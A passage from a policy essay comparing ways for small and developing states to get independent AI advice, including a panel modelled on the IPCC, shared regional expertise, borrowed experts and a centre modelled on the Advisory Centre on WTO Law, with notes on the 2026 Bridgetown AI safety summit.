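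Governments have far less control over the AI panel than over the IPCC. The IPCC's member states meet to set its rules and approve its summaries, but no such meeting controls the AI panel. So no government can delete an awkward graph, and a handful of governments can't delay a report for years. Small states lose the right to object, which they could rarely use well. They also lose the review stage, when someone in each ministry is supposed to read the draft and ask what it means for their country. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), which is about a new panel on drug-resistant infections, treats poorer countries' participation as central to any such body's success.

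The 1.5°C report suggests a way to give weaker states some influence without a veto. Small island states got the IPCC to study a question but could not dictate the answer. The AI panel could accept requests for briefs from groups of small or poor states on the same terms. Large states might flood it with their own requests, but it could publish every request and explain which ones it took up.

The IPCC and the AI panel both include people from the industries they study. In 1990, representatives of oil and coal companies attended the meeting on the IPCC's first summary and could suggest wording. By the second report, in 1995, a co-chair was asking observers to leave the discussion to governments. The IPCC now has a written conflict-of-interest policy and a committee to apply it. One in ten AI panel members works for a large American technology firm, while the share of IPCC authors who work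 for oil companies is far smaller.

The source of the evidence probably matters more than the number of seats. Public agencies measure temperatures, sea levels and ice, and university scientists can run their own climate models, so an oil company can't withhold the data behind a finding it dislikes. AI companies run most of the tests on their newest models themselves and can withhold the data, so the AI panel needs stricter rules on conflicts of interest than the IPCC has.

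## How can a government get advice that answers to it?

Advisers on AI often choose the subject and then look for a country to advise, whereas the small islands' advisers in the climate talks worked on the islands' own demands. A government that wants help with its own questions can hire a few specialists, share some with its neighbours, borrow them from another government, or join an independent centre that advises many governments at a subsidised price. These options differ in who pays, who picks the experts, who the experts answer to, and how much evidence there is that they work.

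### A small unit inside government

A unit of three to five civil servants could read every AI contract before a ministry signs it. The treasury would pay them, and they would answer to a minister. Britain did something similar for technology in general. From 2011, departments needed approval from the new Government Digital Service for their larger technology purchases, and the service estimated that these checks saved more than a billion pounds in five years. That estimate is probably generous because the service was assessing its own work, but it did have the power to refuse purchases. A unit that can only comment will probably see contracts too late to change them.

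A unit of five people can't know medical imaging, cloud contracts and cybersecurity equally well, so it would still need outside advice. It would mainly make the government better at choosing and judging that advice. It could do little if a minister had already promised the country its own language model.

### Sharing experts with the neighbours

Grenada and four other eastern Caribbean states have shared telecoms experts since 2000 through the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority. Its staff draft rules and assess licence applications, and each country then makes its own decision. Ministers from the five states oversee it, and fees from telecoms companies pay for much of the work. The old telephone monopoly ended and calls became cheaper, although calls became cheaper almost everywhere in those years.

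The evidence is better for medicines, which the same countries and some of their neighbours have bought jointly since 1986. A survey in the early 2000s found that joint prices for common drugs were about 40 percent lower than the prices countries got on their own. American aid helped start the scheme, which now covers its costs with a charge on each order.

Caribbean governments want to pool expertise on AI too. In September 2026 the Bahamian minister Sebastian Bastian proposed that they share experts while each keeps control over its own critical decisions, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). Grenada's prime minister, Dickon Mitchell, told ministers of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) in June that no member could manage the digital transition alone (CARICOM (2026)). In July the region's telecoms union called for a common AI framework, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts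 united course for artificial intelligence* (2026).

CARICOM's leaders have since agreed to set up a commission to advise on AI policy, according to Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), which checked a remark by Mia Mottley against the official record. A commission of eminent people could write a good report, but the telecoms authority was useful because it had permanent staff whom a regulator in Dominica could call.

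### Borrowing experts from another government

In 2015 the OECD and UNDP launched Tax Inspectors Without Borders. A tax authority that gets stuck auditing a multinational can ask for an experienced inspector from another country, who visits for about a week at a time and works on the case with the local auditors. The host government chooses the cases and makes the decisions, while the lending government and donors usually pay. Many inspectors come from rich countries, but India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa have also lent some.

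By 2023 the sponsors counted roughly two billion dollars in extra tax from this and related programmes. The local auditors might have collected part of it without help, but the total is still much better evidence than the number of workshops held, because it measures money that companies paid.

Borrowed experts have two employers to please. An inspector from the country where a company has its head office may help move tax away from his own treasury, so the programme's rules try to keep inspectors off such cases. The OECD also wrote many of the rules that the inspectors teach. Developing countries have long complained that those rules favour rich countries, and governments are now negotiating a tax convention at the UN instead.

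A simple AI version could send a tester from the British or Singaporean institute to Lusaka for two weeks to help the health ministry try an X-ray tool on Zambian cases. A rule that barred testers from assessing products from companies based in their own country would exclude Americans from most of the market, so testers from India or Kenya would be especially valuable.

### The Advisory Centre on WTO Law

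The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles trade disputes under a complicated body of law. In its early years, a poor country that wanted to bring a case often had to hire an expensive law firm in Washington or Brussels. Claudia Orozco, a Colombian trade official, thought these countries needed something like a legal aid office. At the WTO's 1999 ministerial conference, governments signed the agreement to create one, as *The Story Behind the ACWL* recounts. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL), which is independent of the WTO, opened in Geneva in 2001.

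Rich countries, including the Nordic countries, the Netherlands and Britain, have paid most of the centre's costs. They can join but can't use its services, according to ACWL's *Members*. The 46 developing countries that have joined pay a contribution based on which of three categories they are in. These contributions originally ranged from 50,000 to 300,000 dollars. The 43 least developed countries that are in the WTO or joining it can use the centre without becoming members.

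Legal opinions and training are free. For help with a dispute, the founding agreement set a fee of 250 dollars an hour, with discounts from 20 percent for the largest developing countries to 90 percent for the least developed, which therefore paid 25 dollars an hour for a specialist lawyer. If two countries entitled to help are on opposite sides of a dispute, the centre can refer one of them to an outside law firm that has agreed to work on the centre's terms.

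The centre has given more than 4,140 legal opinions since it opened, including 158 in 2022, 180 in 2023, 228 in 2024 and 201 in 2025. Only eight of the 36 countries it advised in 2025 were among the least developed, although the advice is free for them. They trade less, so they probably have fewer questions, but a ministry also needs someone who notices when there is something to ask. An AI centre would have the same problem, which is a good reason for a government to have at least a tiny unit of its own.

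Niall Meagher, who directed the centre, wrote that its users had to be sure the advice was free of any political agenda, whether the funders' or the centre's own (Meagher (2015)). An early case tested this when the centre, which several EU governments were funding, helped Peru challenge a European Union rule. The rule allowed only one species of fish to be sold as sardines, so Peru's could not be sold under that name. Peru won in 2002.

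Much of the published praise comes from people connected with the centre. *Delivering International Legal Aid in the Twenty-First Century* attributes the centre's success partly to a clear mandate, and Meagher co-wrote a twenty-year review. Outsiders have produced some evidence too. In *Developing Countries, Dispute Settlement, and the Advisory Centre on WTO Law*, the economists Chad Bown and Rachel McCulloch studied trade disputes from 1995 to 2008. After the centre opened, developing countries brought more cases on their own, pursued them further and fought over smaller amounts of trade. Cheaper legal help could explain these changes, but the countries were also gaining experience in those years.

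In 2004, for example, the centre helped Bangladesh become the first least developed country to bring a WTO complaint, a small case over Indian duties on Bangladeshi car batteries. India dropped the duties the next year, before the case reached a panel of judges.

The centre can't fix the WTO's dispute system. The WTO's appeals body still cannot hear cases, so a country that loses can block the result by appealing. Governments launched only 13 new disputes in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). Demand for the centre's opinions still held up. Governments often seem to want to know where they stand before they get into a dispute, and a ministry about to sign an AI contract is in much the same position.

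Countries are still joining the Centre. In May 2026, officials in Fiji made the case for membership to a parliamentary committee, according to the Parliament of Fiji's *Review Report on the Agreement Establishing the Advisory Centre on WTO Law* (2026). They first took the MPs through the full range of WTO agreements, on the reasonable view that nobody can judge the value of such advice without seeing how much law there is.

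| Option | Who pays | Who picks the experts | To whom they answer | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside government | The treasury | The civil service | A minister | Savings, by the British unit's own estimate |
| Shared regional body | Member states, or fees on companies and orders | Its management, under the members' ministers | The members' ministers | Cheaper medicines in the eastern Caribbean |
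| Borrowed experts | The lending government and donors | The host and the programme together | The host on the case, their employer otherwise | About two billion dollars in tax, by the sponsors' count |
| Independent advice centre | Mostly rich countries, plus members' contributions and fees | The centre | The client government | More trade cases, over smaller sums |

### Could the same model work for AI?

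Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for an AI advice centre with members, fees and a duty to its clients. A UN advisory body came closest in 2024, when it proposed a network of centres to provide training, computing power and data. The UN's scientific panel has suggested regional testing institutes. Neither the centres nor the institutes would be obliged to take a ministry's side in a negotiation with a vendor.

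Other fields are slowly copying the trade centre. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, has adopted in principle the statute of a centre to help governments with investment disputes. The commission has not yet decided where the centre will be, what it will cost or how much each member will pay (UNCITRAL).

An AI centre would be harder to run in one respect, because nobody outside an AI company can read its internal tests of a frontier model, whereas trade law is public and a lawyer in Geneva can read everything the other side's lawyer can. The centre would therefore do best reviewing documents. It could check a cloud contract for the price after the first term, tell a ministry what a vendor's test results leave out, or go through a memorandum with an AI company line by line. Many governments would ask the same questions, and the centre could publish its answers without naming the client.

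It would also need strict rules for its staff, since good AI contract specialists will often have worked for vendors. The trade centre's practice of acting only on request is also worth copying, because it lets the ministry pick the subject.

### What states asked for in Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers planned no negotiated agreement, and military uses of AI were off the agenda, Global Issues reported. Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include shared approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that can't yet do these things. He wanted it ready within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks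 worldwide* (2026). His term ends in December, so his successor will have to push for it.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

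All this would help, but the Call asks for money from companies and foundations that have a stake in the advice they already give. The accounts of the summit mention no request for a say in who picks the experts. Brad Smith, the vice chair of Microsoft, told the delegates by video that AI should spread faster in the global south. He may be right, but Microsoft would sell much of that AI.

The day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief whose main argument is that a country can build AI capacity without frontier models. A country can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build its own, and should choose based on the problem it wants to solve (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). The panel said that data is the most reusable investment and currently gets the least money. With curated local data, an open model and rented computers,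 a country can produce a decent language model at modest cost.

This advice is slightly at odds with the shared pools of chips. A pool would help universities adapt models, but chips age quickly and are of little use without local data. Donors like the pools because they are easy to announce. A set of test questions in Jamaican Creole would cost far less and would still be useful when the next model came out. allAfrica reported that the panel's brief supports such tests.

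### The proposed fund and the research hubs

Guterres has proposed a $3 billion Global Fund for AI. In a policy brief for the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, Aishwarya Narayanan and a colleague explain that the fund would pay for skills, data and computing power to give every country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". Contributions would be voluntary. Split evenly among the 134 countries of the UN's developing-country bloc, the money would come to about $22 million each, enough to pay for a good testing team for years but not to build a large data centre.

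A thirtieth of the fund, 100 million dollars, could permanently endow an advice centre. At a 4 percent return, it would yield 4 million dollars a year. That should cover perhaps fifteen or twenty specialists, who would not need to satisfy donors each year to keep their funding.

Some local expertise is already growing in research hubs. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security plans degree programmes, professional courses and hands-on training. Its project on harms to women and girls is building a register of those harms with help from community organisations, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). In February 2026, fifteen organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which will gather evidence of harm where it happens. Its Asian members include a centre for responsible AI at the Indian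 Institute of Technology in Madras and a Malaysian research institute.

Officials from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India belong to the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network. They can ask one another what a vendor charged, which an outside adviser probably won't tell them. Germany's aid agency is a partner, and the Global Center acts as the network's secretariat.

British and Canadian aid pays for the African hub, and the network of fifteen includes a laboratory owned by Cognizant, an IT company that sells to governments. So these bodies don't answer to African or Asian governments either, although their staff know the local languages and laws and will still be there when a project ends. A government could change this a little by paying a hub for even a small part of its work, because a paying client can choose the question.

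### Three objections

Specialists tend to leave. A ministry that trains a good AI tester may well lose her within three years to a bank whose salary it can't match. Companies compete less for the non-engineers whom the World Bank thinks ministries need most. The trade centre in Geneva brings in government lawyers for nine months of paid training and then sends them home. A regional body could pay better than any one ministry, though it might hire the best people away from its own members. A ministry can also cheaply avoid some of the loss by keeping the tester's questions, the correct answers and the past results, so that her successor can start from there.

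Pooled bodies often end up depending on donors again, which is a serious objection because aid is shrinking. A cash crisis at the WTO in 2025 cut the number of officials trained under its own programmes by 31 percent, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Report Highlights Strong Technical Assistance Delivery Despite Funding Constraints in 2025*. The OECD had projected that aid as a whole might fall by as much as 23 percent that year. Joint drug purchasing in the Caribbean avoids the problem by charging its users. An AI body could do the same by negotiating contracts for its members and keeping 1 or 2 percent, but it would then earn more when governments bought more, so it would need a fixed fee for advising them not to buy. Donor money does less damage when donors can't choose the questions or see the answers.

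Local experts may also see very little without access to the models. This is largely true for frontier models, as the Mythos case showed. But ministries mostly buy other products, which vendors have to show in order to sell and buyers can insist on trying first. Countries that buy together have more bargaining power. Mottley wants the right to cut off a model written into the sale, and Emmanuel Macron told the summit that companies should have to accept safety principles before they get access to a market. A vendor might reject a clause like that from Barbados alone but would be more reluctant to lose the whole Caribbean.

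### Rules that cost little

A government can adopt some protections this year without hiring anyone. The simplest is to publish its agreements. In November 2026 Jamaica's prime minister, Andrew Holness, announced that the cabinet had approved a memorandum on AI infrastructure with investors he didn't name, and the government then had to calm public concern, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *AI plans under scrutiny* (2026). Jamaicans can't judge whether the deal is good. Slovakia has had a stronger rule since 2011. Most public contracts there take effect only after the government has put them online, so vendors that want to be paid have a reason to make sure it does. The rule would also have to cover non-binding memorandums, because many agreements with AI companies take that form.

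Governments can also require advisers to state, on the first page of every submission, who pays them and who funds the payer. They should publish the same information about secondees in a single list. The jar-of-coins experiment suggests that disclosure is more useful as a reason to ask someone else than as a way of correcting biased advice.

Small countries need to design cooling-off periods with more care, because a two-year ban on joining any technology company may send departing officials abroad. A narrower rule would stop them from selling to their old ministry for a year, and would keep secondees away from purchases that involve their employer or its funders.

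The most useful rule may be to get a second opinion before signing, from someone the vendor didn't suggest and who is paid by a different funder. One percent of the average British AI contract, about 22,000 pounds, would pay for a couple of weeks of a specialist's time. Governments that can't afford that could review each other's contracts. If officials in Saint Lucia and Grenada did this, neither would need to understand the model to notice that their own country had been offered a lower price.
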